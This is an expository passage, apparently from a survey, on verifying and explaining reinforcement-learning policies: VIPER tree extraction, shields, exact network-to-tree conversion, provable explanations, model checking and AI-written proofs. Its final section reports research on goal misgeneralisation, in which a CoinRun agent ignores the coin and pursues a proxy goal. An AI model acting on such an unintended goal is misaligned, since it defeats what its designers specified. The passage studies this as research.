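*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) makes the best-known case for this approach. Its algorithm, VIPER, turns a neural policy into a decision tree, which then replaces the network.

### How VIPER trains a tree

Training a tree directly by reinforcement learning worked badly in their tests. On cart-pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, an earlier method of this kind earned only 104.3 of 200 points after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER instead starts with a trained neural policy, called the oracle, and goes through these steps:

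1. Let the oracle control the agent, and record each state with the oracle's action.
2. Give each recorded state the weight w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V and Q are the oracle's values. This is the reward that the worst action would lose.
3. Draw a training set from the records, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fit a decision tree to it.
4. Let the tree control the agent. Record the states it reaches with the actions the oracle would have taken there, and add them to the earlier records.
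5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that does best in tests.

Step 4, data aggregation, comes from an older method called DAGGER. An imitator's mistakes take it to states that the oracle never visited, and this step supplies the right actions for those states. VIPER added the weights.

Suppose the oracle is the network that copies tree A. VIPER adds up rewards without discounting, which gives these weights in the four states where tree B disagrees with the oracle.

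| State | Reward if the car brakes, like the oracle | Reward after the worst action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 2) | 1 | −5 | 6 |
| (6, 3) | 3 | −5 | 8 |

VIPER therefore gives no weight to the two harmless disagreements and a large weight to the two that lead to a crash. If the records contain every state once, the weights of tree B's errors total 14 and those of the cautious tree C's errors total 10. A learner choosing between them would pick tree C, although both have 90% fidelity.

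However, a poorly chosen reward produces poor weights. With a crash penalty of 1 instead of 10, accelerating at (6, 2) earns 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 points, so braking becomes the worst action and the weight falls to zero. The same happens at (6, 3). VIPER would then give no weight to copying the braking that keeps the car safe in these states.

Data aggregation can also miss an error. If every run starts ten units from the wall, the oracle accelerates at distances 10, 9 and 7 and brakes at 4, 2 and 1. A learner that places its threshold halfway between 4 and 7 sets it at 5.5, which produces a tree equivalent to tree B at whole-number distances. Starting from ten units, tree B takes the same actions as the oracle, so step 4 adds no new states and the error remains. An engineer therefore still has to verify the tree.

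### The performance bound

Bastani and colleagues first prove that the reward an imitator loses relative to the oracle is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over the steps the imitator takes, where a is the imitator's action and V and Q are again the oracle's values. From nine units, for example, the oracle collects 4 points and tree B collects −2. The difference of 6 equals V − Q at (6, 2), where tree B makes its only mistake on that drive by accelerating.

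They then show that, with high probability and after enough rounds of training, some imitator satisfies

reward(imitator) ≥ reward(oracle) − Tε − c

Here T is the number of steps in a run, ε is the average weighted error of the best policy of the permitted form on the collected data, and c is a remainder that stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound for DAGGER has uTε in place of Tε, where ε is now the unweighted error and u is the largest loss of reward that one wrong action can cause. If one mistake can lose all later reward, u can be as large as T, and the possible loss grows with T². With the weights, the possible loss grows only with T, provided the imitator is accurate in the critical states.

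One of their examples shows how weighting all errors equally can favour the worse policy. An agent in a corridor can collect the largest reward only by walking left and stepping down just before the end. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the oracle in only one state but collects nothing, while a policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects a reward nearly as large as the largest one.

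The bound doesn't strictly apply to VIPER. Its proof requires a learning procedure with guarantees that no known procedure for decision trees has, so VIPER uses a heuristic instead. The bound gives a reason to expect weighting to help, but the evidence that it helps trees comes from experiments.

### What the trees achieved in 2018

In the Atari game Pong, the oracle was a deep Q-network that achieved a perfect score of 21. Bastani and colleagues trained trees with and without the weights and compared the smallest ones that reached a given score.

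| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with unweighted imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

They had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they could not prove that the tree never loses. Instead, they measured its robustness, which is how far the inputs can shift before the tree's action changes. For each leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the distance to the nearest input that leads there, and the smallest of these distances is the robustness. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, checking a neural network at the same states, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

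Robustness is a poor proxy for safety. At distance 9, tree A keeps accelerating as long as the sensor error is under 3 units. Tree B's action stays the same for errors of up to almost 4 units, so tree B is more robust than tree A in this state, even though it crashes from there.

Bastani and colleagues could prove safety for a simpler version of Pong with a known model. A ball bounces around a box, and the paddle at the bottom must never miss it. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the top half always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies after each return. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that got a perfect score, as did the network it imitated. Z3, a general-purpose solver, nevertheless found a counterexample for this tree, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and may miss it.

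Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found a region where the tree took a clearly poor action. They added one test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Lengthening the paddle by one unit also worked. Each check took less than five seconds. The manual repair seems to be the paper's best evidence that readability helps verification, because the solver found the fault but people used the tree's structure to fix it.

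The cart-pole results were more limited. A tree with a single test earned the perfect score of 200, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and under a linear approximation of the motion. Despite their perfect scores, neither the original network nor its tree was stable in the strict sense of settling at the target. To get a provably stable tree, Bastani and colleagues had to imitate a conventional controller instead of a neural network.

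### Policies written as programs

A tree that compares one feature at a time with a fixed number can't express a stopping distance directly, but a program can. Let room(v) = v(v + 1)/2, the distance the car covers if it moves at speed v for one step and then brakes. A program for the car could be:

- If d > room(min(v + 1, 3)), accelerate.
- Otherwise, if d > room(v), keep the speed.
- Otherwise, brake.

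Starting from nine units, this program covers eight units of road and stops safely, while tree A covers only four. A tree using tests on d and v alone can reproduce the program with seven of them, but it would need more for a car with a higher top speed. The program would need only a new number in place of 3. The program's proof is also short. The car accelerates or keeps its speed only when it will still have room to stop afterwards, and braking preserves that room, as in the proof for tree A.

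Researchers have tried several ways to find such programs automatically. One is PIRL, the method Verma and colleagues used to produce the readable racing programs. Bastani and colleagues point out that PIRL aimed for interpretability, and that neural networks outperformed its programs even on cart-pole.

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu, Xiong and colleagues make verification part of the search for a program. The program must be simple, such as a linear formula for the action, and it must imitate the network and have an inductive invariant. If the proof fails for some starting states, the search adds another branch to the program to cover them. The network still controls the agent, but the program works as a shield, replacing any network action that would take the system outside the invariant.

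REVEL, from *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), extends this idea to training. It begins with a program already proved safe and repeats three steps:

1. Combine the program with a neural network, which acts only when its action keeps the agent within the program's invariant.
2. Train the network to earn more reward while the program keeps exploration safe.
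3. Distil the combination into a new program, and prove that program safe before using it.

REVEL never has to verify the network, because its proof covers any action the network proposes. But like other shields, it needs a model that accounts for the environment's worst-case behavior. The final policy is only partly readable, since a person can see from the program why it overrides the network, but not why the network chose its action.

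### Whether structured policies perform as well

VIPER's perfect scores came from simple games. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous movements, its decision tree scored 4,014 points, about 96% of the network's 4,189. The tree performed well, but its 9,757 nodes were far too many for anyone to read as a whole.

The Pong tree also received simpler inputs than the oracle, which worked from images. The tree's inputs were seven numbers extracted from those images, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, where most proofs need a model based on such quantities anyway. But a robot that used the tree with a camera would need software to extract the numbers, and a proof about the tree would not cover that software's errors.

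*Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) compared tree-based models with a trained network on a different task, driving a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid. The network collected 159 passengers on average in 1,000 steps. A single tree of depth 10 collected 147, about 8% fewer. A combination of 100 trees collected 158 but would be much harder to read than the single tree.

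Imitating one particular policy can make a tree larger than it needs to be. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) instead search for the best policy that any tree of a given depth can represent. In their example of a robot crossing a slippery maze, the best policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4, while the best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3, only half a step more.

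Their tool, DTPAYNT, works as follows:

1. Find the best policy in the current group, ignoring the limit on depth.
2. If it is no better than the best small tree found so far, discard the whole group.
3. Otherwise, ask a solver whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent it. If so, save that tree.
4. If not, use the solver's reason for the failure to divide the group, and search each part.

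On one problem with 1.5 million states, the tool reduced a tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the best performance. For a model of a consensus protocol, it found a tree with 10 tests that achieved 93% of the best performance and was about 38 times smaller than the one from a standard tool. In some problems a tree of depth 2 was optimal, even though the optimal policy computed by a standard model checker did not fit in a tree of depth 5. This supports the idea that a simple policy often exists among many equally good ones.

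The method needs a complete model of the decision problem, which a reinforcement learning agent usually doesn't have. Finding an optimal tree is also NP-hard, so the method scales only when a small tree performs well enough. Within those limits, these results are stronger evidence than VIPER's that readable policies can perform well.

### Whether structure makes proofs cheap

A binary tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, so a question about one decision has at most 385 cases, compared with up to 2³⁰⁰ for a network with 300 ReLUs. The tree's advantage is real, but VIPER's timings probably overstate its present size because neural network verifiers have improved greatly since 2018, as the ACAS Xu results show.

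The timings also compare the tree with a network it was not trained to imitate. The Pong oracle used images, so Bastani and colleagues trained a different network on the seven extracted features for Reluplex to check. However, the answers for the tree were more precise, to within 0.00001 rather than 0.1 for the network.

Even for trees, proofs get harder as they cover more steps. The 31-node tree for simple Pong has 16 leaves, so 40 steps allow 16⁴⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, sequences of leaves. Z3 avoided checking nearly all of them, but solvers can't always do this.

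Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, tested a tiny policy for an underpowered car that must climb a hill. The network had one hidden neuron, and an equivalent tree had three leaves. They unrolled the closed loop and gave the solver 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours. It ran out of time beyond 38 steps with the network and beyond 64 with the tree. For cart-pole, the solver could not check any controller in either form beyond ten steps by this method. The tree let the solver check more steps of the car task, but the repeated decisions remained the main difficulty.

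In a finite problem with a known model, a policy's structure may not help verification at all, because a probabilistic model checker needs only the policy's action in each state. Andriushchenko and colleagues want small trees so that machines as well as people can analyse them further, but for this check a small tree mainly helps the reader.

### From the tree to the network

VIPER's proofs apply to the agent because a decision tree replaces the neural network. If the network stays in control, a proof about the tree is not enough, because the network may act differently.

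Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use Z3 to search for runs of the taxi with a given property, such as an endless loop in which it never collects a passenger. Z3 could not handle even very modest versions of this search on the network, but it found thousands of such runs of the tree-based model within minutes. They note that if Z3 finds no such run of the tree-based model up to some length, the network may still have one.

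Counterexamples carry over from a readable policy to the network it imitates more easily than proofs do, because someone can replay each one on the network. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did this and found that many runs were common to both policies. By contrast, the fault in the simple Pong tree was absent from the network it imitated, so distillation had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had other faults.

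An exact conversion removes the problem. Chang and colleagues turn a ReLU network into a tree that chooses the same action for every possible input. Starting with the whole input space, they apply three rules:

1. If some ReLU can be either on or off in the current region, split the region at the point where it switches.
2. If every ReLU is fixed but more than one action could still have the highest score, split the region where the scores are equal.
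3. If only one action can win, make the region a leaf.

Linear programs identify empty regions, so the tree leaves out branches that no input can reach.

For the toy network from the previous section, the rules split first at distances 6 and 7, where the ReLUs switch on, and then at 6.5, where the score changes sign. The network therefore brakes up to 6.5 and accelerates beyond it. Tree A makes the same choices at whole distances, but at 6.25 it accelerates while the network brakes. A proof about tree A therefore also holds for the network in the toy car, but may not hold for the network in a car with a more precise sensor.

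Chang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions, the size of the tree grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers. The exponent depends on the number of inputs and layers, so the tree could still be enormous for a policy with many inputs. They converted all of their small test controllers in under a minute. Using a method that follows sets of states forward in time, they verified the trees up to 21 times faster than the networks for the hill-climbing car and up to twice as fast for cart-pole. Because the tree and the network are equivalent, the network can keep control of the agent.

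Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues doubted that exact equivalence would be practical for their networks, and proposed a looser guarantee in which the tree gives a *set* of actions for each state and the network's action is always in that set. They left building such trees to future work. In the car example, the tree would permit only braking at distances up to 6 and any action at greater distances. The car's invariant already holds for every policy within these limits, including the toy network.

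### Small for a person, structured for a solver

People and solvers benefit from different features of a policy, though small size helps both. The 7,967-node Pong tree took 36 to 40 seconds per robustness check, more than ten times as long as the 769-node tree. But solvers can handle much larger trees than people can. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe their tree-based model as small enough for the solver Z3 but much too large for a human. They consider a single tree small for a person if its depth is 4 or less, which means at most 16 leaves.

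Meaningful features help only the reader, because the solver would receive the same problem if an engineer relabelled distance as "input 1". Exact conversion mainly helps the solver. Each test in the converted tree can compare a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold, and a person may find a long list of such tests no clearer than the network. Robust training made one of the navigation networks much faster to verify without making its policy more readable.

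The conditions in the stopping-distance program match the way the car moves, so a reader can see why the car brakes and a prover can use them to show that it remains safe. This advantage comes from using the right quantity, though, and in this example a person supplied it.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing a policy as a program also lets researchers use tools for verifying ordinary software, which have recently become much more capable. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs.

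Claude turned existing tests into specifications and proved that the tested code would not crash under stated conditions. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports about 180 million lines of proof for 239 entry points, typically about 600,000 lines each. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the new version correct. Ordinary tests had missed one bug in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

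These libraries are not learned policies, so we can only infer what the results mean for reinforcement learning. A policy such as the stopping-distance program is much shorter than most software libraries, and an AI system could plausibly find its invariant and write the proof. The same approach might turn a simulator test, such as "the car does not crash from ten units", into a theorem about every standing start. This would make policies written as programs more attractive to engineers who need proofs.

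But the project also weakens the case for readability. Claude worked on compiled code, which is much harder for people to read than the original programs, and the proofs are far too long to read. If AI systems can prove properties of such code, verification may require a policy to have a precise structure but not to be readable. This may not extend to large neural policies in a closed loop, where a proof must also account for millions of learned numbers and a model of the environment.

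The proofs are also limited to the stated properties and inputs of single-threaded programs, for one type of processor in a modelled version of Linux. As Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, someone must first specify how the software should behave. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Readable policies may become more useful for getting these right than for the proof itself. An engineer who reads "if d > room(v), keep the speed" can question the assumption that the brakes always work, which a proof checker would not flag.

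## Explanations that come with a proof

An engineer can examine a readable program line by line, but can't do this with a neural policy. A verifier can help by proving that certain features of the state were enough to produce a decision. Unlike a saliency map or a surrogate, such an explanation can't misdescribe the network, though it may tell the reader less than it seems to.

### Abductive explanations and contrastive examples

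Suppose a network N receives an input v and chooses the action c. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features E whose values alone guarantee that choice. Bassan and colleagues give the condition as

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = c

A *contrastive example* is a set of features C that could change the choice by taking other values:

for some input x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside C, and N(x) ≠ c

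A verifier can check either condition with one query. To test E, it fixes the features in E, leaves the rest free and searches for an input that leads to a different action. If there is none, E is an explanation. To test C, it fixes the features outside C and runs the same search, but here finding such an input confirms the example.

The full set of features is always an explanation, but it tells the reader nothing. An explanation is *minimal* if it stops working when any one feature is removed, and *minimum* if no other explanation has fewer features. A greedy algorithm finds a minimal one:

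1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, and ask the verifier whether the action can now change.
3. If it can, fix that feature again. If it can't, leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

Suppose a car has a radar and two cameras, each of which reports "near" or "far". The car brakes if the radar or both cameras report "near", and at the moment all three do. If the algorithm tries the radar first, it frees the radar, because the cameras are enough to make the car brake, and must then keep both cameras. If it tries the cameras first, it frees both and keeps only the radar. Both explanations are minimal, but only the second, with one sensor, is minimum.

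Contrastive examples give a direct way to find a minimum explanation. Here the minimal ones are the radar with the left camera and the radar with the right camera. Every explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive example, since otherwise all the features in that example would be free and the action could change. A set that meets this requirement is called a hitting set, and the smallest hitting set, here the radar alone, is a minimum explanation. Small contrastive examples are often easy to find because networks tend to be sensitive to small changes in their input.

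### One explanation for braking and for crashing

The table compares minimum explanations for three of the car's policies at (6, 2).

| Policy | Action at (6, 2) | Minimum explanation | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | Brake | d = 6 | The car stops 5 units from the wall |
| Tree B | Accelerate | d = 6 | The car crashes |
| Stopping-distance program | Keep speed | d = 6 and v = 2 | The car stops 1 unit from the wall |

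At distance 6, tree A brakes and tree B accelerates, whatever the speed. "The distance is 6" is therefore a proved explanation of both actions, even though tree B's is fatal. The proofs show only that the input determines the action, not whether the action is safe.

The program needs a longer explanation because it takes speed into account, as a good driver would. The shorter explanations, which researchers usually prefer, belong here to the policies that ignore something important.

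### Explaining a whole run

Bassan and colleagues extended these definitions to runs of k steps. An explanation of a run is a list of feature sets E₁, …, Eₖ, one for each state. If the features in these sets keep their values and each state follows from the one before, the policy must choose the same k actions. The paper compares four ways to find such a list.

- **Full unrolling** copies the network k times, as in multi-step verification, and explains the result as if it were one large network.
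- **Independent steps** explains each decision separately and joins the results. This is fast, but it ignores the way each state limits the next.
- **Incremental search** starts with every feature of every state fixed, then frees what it can in the first state, the second, and so on. While all later states are fixed, the current action has to change before any later one can. Each query therefore needs only one copy of the network.
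- **Reverse search** finds contrastive examples at single steps, then works backwards to check whether earlier steps could lead to them. It discards the impossible ones, adds any earlier features that would also have to change, and computes the smallest hitting set.

Tree B's drive from (9, 0) to the wall takes five decisions. Explaining each decision independently requires five values, the distance at each step. Incremental search requires only two values, the distance of 9 in the first state and the speed of 2 in the third.

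Speed 3 in the fourth state is also enough on its own. Only two of tree B's drives have that speed in that state, those that start from a standstill at nine and ten units. In both, the car accelerates three times and then brakes twice. The drive from ten units ends safely, so this explanation of the crash is also a proved explanation of a safe drive. Distance 6 in the third state, where tree B makes its mistake, would be an equally short explanation, but the definition gives no reason to prefer it.

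### Results on two navigation tasks

Bassan and colleagues tested the methods on GridWorld, where an agent crosses a 10 × 10 grid, and TurtleBot, a navigation robot. They recorded 100 runs of each. They also counted the first step of each run, the first two steps and so on as separate executions, which gave 931 executions for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. The time limit was three hours per step of an execution. In the table, size is the average number of values in an explanation.

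| Aim | Method | GridWorld: time, size, solved | TurtleBot: time, size, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Full unrolling | 304 s, 33, 98% | 1,084 s, 6, 91.2% |
| Minimal | Independent steps | 1 s, 34, 99.9% | 1 s, 24, 100% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 s, 18, 99.7% | 764 s, 6, 97.1% |
| Minimum | Full unrolling | 405 s, 14, 29.8% | 2,228 s, 6, 27.1% |
| Minimum | Independent steps | 4 s, 35, 98.3% | 77 s, 17, 100% |
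| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 s, 7, 17.9% | 637 s, 6, 28.8% |
| Minimum | Reverse | 39 s, 7, 99.7% | 267 s, 5, 96.8% |

Explaining each step independently does not guarantee a minimal or minimum explanation for the run, and it produced much larger explanations. The TurtleBot rules show why. When the robot turns by 30°, its laser readings shift by one place, so fixing a reading at one step also fixes it at the next. Reverse search was the only method that guaranteed a minimum explanation and solved nearly every case. The averages exclude unsolved cases, so the incremental method's average of 7 in GridWorld comes from fewer than a fifth of the executions, probably the easier ones.

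Some of the explanations are very short. In one eight-step GridWorld run, five of the 64 input values forced the agent along its whole path. These values were part of its starting location and one sensor reading at the sixth step. But the networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 neurons for GridWorld and two of 32 for TurtleBot. In the TurtleBot runs, the robot also did nothing but turn, except perhaps at the last step.

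Bassan and colleagues also tested the general-purpose explainers LIME and SHAP. They let each pick as many features as the reverse method had used, then checked whether those features guaranteed the actions. For a single decision, LIME's features guaranteed the action in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP's did in 2% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither explainer exceeded 2.1% on either task, and for seven or more steps both scored zero.

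This is good evidence that a list of important features is not a guarantee. It is also a strict test for tools that were not designed to give guarantees. When the list must be as short as possible, one wrong feature will usually make it fail, even if the other features would help a person understand the decision.

### How hard different models are to explain

Researchers can also compare types of model by how hard it is to prove explanations of their decisions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its decisions are computationally easier to answer. The paper studies models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

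| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features guarantee the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there an explanation with at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features change the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

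"Polynomial" means that an efficient algorithm exists. The other entries mean that researchers expect none, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems probably remain hard even for a program that gets instant answers to NP problems. A program can check an explanation of a tree's decision just by visiting the leaves that the fixed features allow and seeing whether they all give the same answer, but a network has no such short list of cases to check.

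The results support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than trees or linear models. But they don't put trees ahead of linear models, because finding a smallest explanation is hard for trees and easy for linear models, while counting inputs is easy for trees and hard for linear models. Barceló and colleagues also prove, under technical assumptions, that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable in this sense than networks with 36.

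They don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability. The measure concerns the worst case and single decisions, and it depends on which questions one asks. A linear model with a thousand features does well on three of the four questions, although few people would call it readable.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to questions about a model's overall logic. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies it to combinations of models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies it to models that add up a separate function of each feature.

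### Too large or too cautious

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) acknowledges that explanations with formal guarantees are often too long for people to understand, and *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) adds that computing the smallest ones is not a realistic solution. The largest minimal explanation in GridWorld had 112 values.

These explanations are long partly because the guarantee has to cover every combination of the free features, including combinations that never occur. For example, an exact explanation of why the stopping-distance program brakes at (4, 3) needs both values, because at speed 3 the program would accelerate if the wall were ten units away. But a car that starts from a standstill covers 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units before it reaches speed 3, so at that speed it is never more than 4 units from the wall. If the verifier is given this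 constraint, speed alone explains the braking. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) develops definitions that use such constraints. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that restricting explanations to realistic inputs can change how hard they are to compute, depending on how complicated the input distribution is.

One reply to the objection is to accept a few exceptions. A *probabilistic* abductive explanation requires only that

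P(N(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E) ≥ δ

At (5, 0), the stopping-distance program accelerates, and the exact explanation again needs both values. With all forty states equally likely and δ = 0.9, "the car is standing still" is enough, because the program accelerates from nine of the ten standing starts. The exception is the car one unit from the wall, where accelerating would cause a crash. A customer who wants to know why a bank refused a loan may accept rare exceptions, but a safety engineer is often looking for them. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) reports that computing these probabilistic explanations exactly is also usually unrealistic, and offers efficient approximations.

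Another reply is to let the free features vary only a little, as *FAME* (2026) and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) do, so that an explanation has to hold only for inputs close to the actual one. Suppose tree A is at (10, 2) and the distance can vary by at most 3 units. Tree A then accelerates whatever the exact values are, so the smallest explanation contains no features. This empty explanation proves that the decision is robust but gives no reason for it. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) also proves that finding a smallest explanation of this kind for a network is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so the restriction doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty.

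*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes *inflated* explanations, which give a range for each feature instead of one value and keep the full guarantee. They seem more useful for the car. Tree A brakes at (6, 2) because the distance is between 1 and 6, and tree B accelerates because the distance is between 6 and 10. An engineer who knows that a car at top speed needs more than 6 units can see from tree B's range that something is wrong.

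### Explaining a counterexample

A counterexample shows that the system can fail, but not which step was to blame. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) notes that counterexamples can be too long for a reader to find the reason for the failure. Its method uses Shapley values to divide responsibility among the states of the failing run, treating states, rather than features, as the players. It fixes the actions taken in some states, allows any action in the others, and checks whether the failure is still unavoidable.

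In tree B's crash from (9, 0), a different choice at any one of (9, 0), (8, 1) or (6, 2) would have avoided the wall, provided the car drove safely afterwards. No choice at (3, 3) or (1, 2) could have helped. The first three states therefore get a responsibility of 1/3 each, and the last two get zero. The mistake at (6, 2) gets the same responsibility as the decision to set off, so an engineer would do better to look for the *last* state with any responsibility, which is (6, 2).

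Baier and colleagues show that a program can compute these values efficiently for safety requirements under the assumption that choices in states outside the run are also safe. If those choices may work against the requirement, the problem becomes #P-complete. In a case study, Baier and colleagues used the method to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) instead compares the failing run with similar ones. Visiting a state counts as a cause of the failure if all the most similar runs that avoid the state also avoid the failure. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), causal analysis is also used in industry to explain counterexamples, as part of RuleBase, IBM's platform for verifying hardware.

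In a system that involves chance, one run may not be enough to show that the probability of failure is too high. The counterexample can then be a whole strategy, with an action for every state. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, turn such strategies into decision trees. They first give each state an importance:

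importance(s) = P(the run visits s, given that it ends in failure)

States with high importance appear more often in the training data, so the tree is more likely to get them right. Unlike VIPER's weights, this importance doesn't depend on how much worse a wrong action would be. The model of a protocol that should stop two users from accessing two resources at once had about 10¹³ states. The counterexample strategy covered 1,894 of them, and a tree with 19 nodes reproduced the strategy's probability of failure to within 0.7%.

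A program can also use a counterexample to repair the policy. *VESPA* (2026) adapts policies written in symbolic form. It notes that the states where a violation occurs are of little use for the repair, because by then the violation can't be prevented. It therefore works back from those states through the recorded actions to an earlier region. How many steps back it should go depends on the property.

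### Checking and explaining the same policy

Saulières recommends model checking as a way to analyse what an agent has learned. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, does this for a neural policy that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The model has 717 states and comes from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. COOL-MC, the tool, works in four steps:

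1. Follow the policy from the initial state and record every state it can reach, with the transition probabilities.
2. Label the states with medical facts, such as "severe organ failure", or with the feature that most influences the policy there.
3. Use a probabilistic model checker to compute the exact probability of events described with these labels.
4. Remove one feature from the network's input, and compute the probabilities again.

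The model checker proved that the highest survival probability any policy can achieve in this model is 0.8751, and that the trained policy achieves it. But the explanations showed that the policy relied mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. This was the most important feature in 93.4% of states, and removing it reduced survival more than removing any other feature. Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, which could fail where the last dose is less closely linked to the patient's condition than in the model.

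Here the explanation raised a concern that the proof did not, though the concern remains unproved. The survival probabilities are exact for the model, but the importance ranking comes from shuffling feature values, which can produce combinations that no real patient could have. Removing a feature also gives the network inputs unlike those it trained on. A test on patients whose earlier doses did not match their condition would be more convincing. Gross warns that the benchmark should not guide treatment, and its data reflect medical practice from 2001 to 2012.

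In *COOL-MC* (2026), Gross applies the tool to a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The policy runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 2.9% and fills the storage with probability 1.1%. The policy relies mainly on the age of the platelets in stock. Gross then replaced the policy's medium-large orders with smaller ones and ran the model checker again. Neither probability changed much, which suggests that the policy places those orders when there is already plenty of stock.

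Unlike an abductive explanation, this kind of explanation connects a decision to its consequences. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes a method by Kobialka and colleagues that automatically searches for the smallest change to a strategy that makes a good outcome likely. But these methods need a model of the environment and can only find changes that improve an outcome someone has already specified.

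## Behaviour that no specification covers

Constraints, shields and proofs can protect only what someone has specified. Suppose a dog steps onto the toy car's road. The car's state contains only its distance and speed, so no cost, shield or invariant for the car can refer to the dog. Under tree A, the car runs over the dog, although the proof that it never hits the wall is still correct.

A person who reads tree A could notice the gap in advance. The tree tests only the distance to the wall, so the car won't brake for a dog.

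### The incompleteness argument

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue more generally, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, that people need interpretability when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. If engineers could write down everything they wanted from a system, they could optimise and test for it directly.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An engineer who knows how often a car's brakes fail can put that number into the model and calculate the chance of a crash. But if the model leaves out the possibility of a dog in the road, the calculation won't account for it.

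Two of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples matter most for agents. One is safety, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. The other is a mismatched objective, where the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal. For example, a clinical system might optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment.

They also name systems that don't need explanations. Aircraft collision avoidance is one, because people have studied the problem well enough to trust the system's decisions. It was also an early target for neural network verification, probably because its main requirement, keeping aircraft apart, is unusually easy to state.

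The argument identifies a limit of formal proofs, but it doesn't establish that explanations work beyond that limit. Someone still has to notice what the specification omits, and participants in the user studies often missed faults even when the explanation showed them. Once someone notices the dog, an engineer can add it to the specification, so interpretability may be most useful for improving specifications. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one of the ways to make such gaps visible.

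### An agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a clear example of behaviour that nobody had specified. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates each level at random, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

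The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent's abilities carry over to a new setting, but it acts as if it had a different goal from the one training rewarded.

The reward function was correct, but the set of training situations was incomplete. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "move right" led to the same reward, and nothing in training favoured the first over the second.

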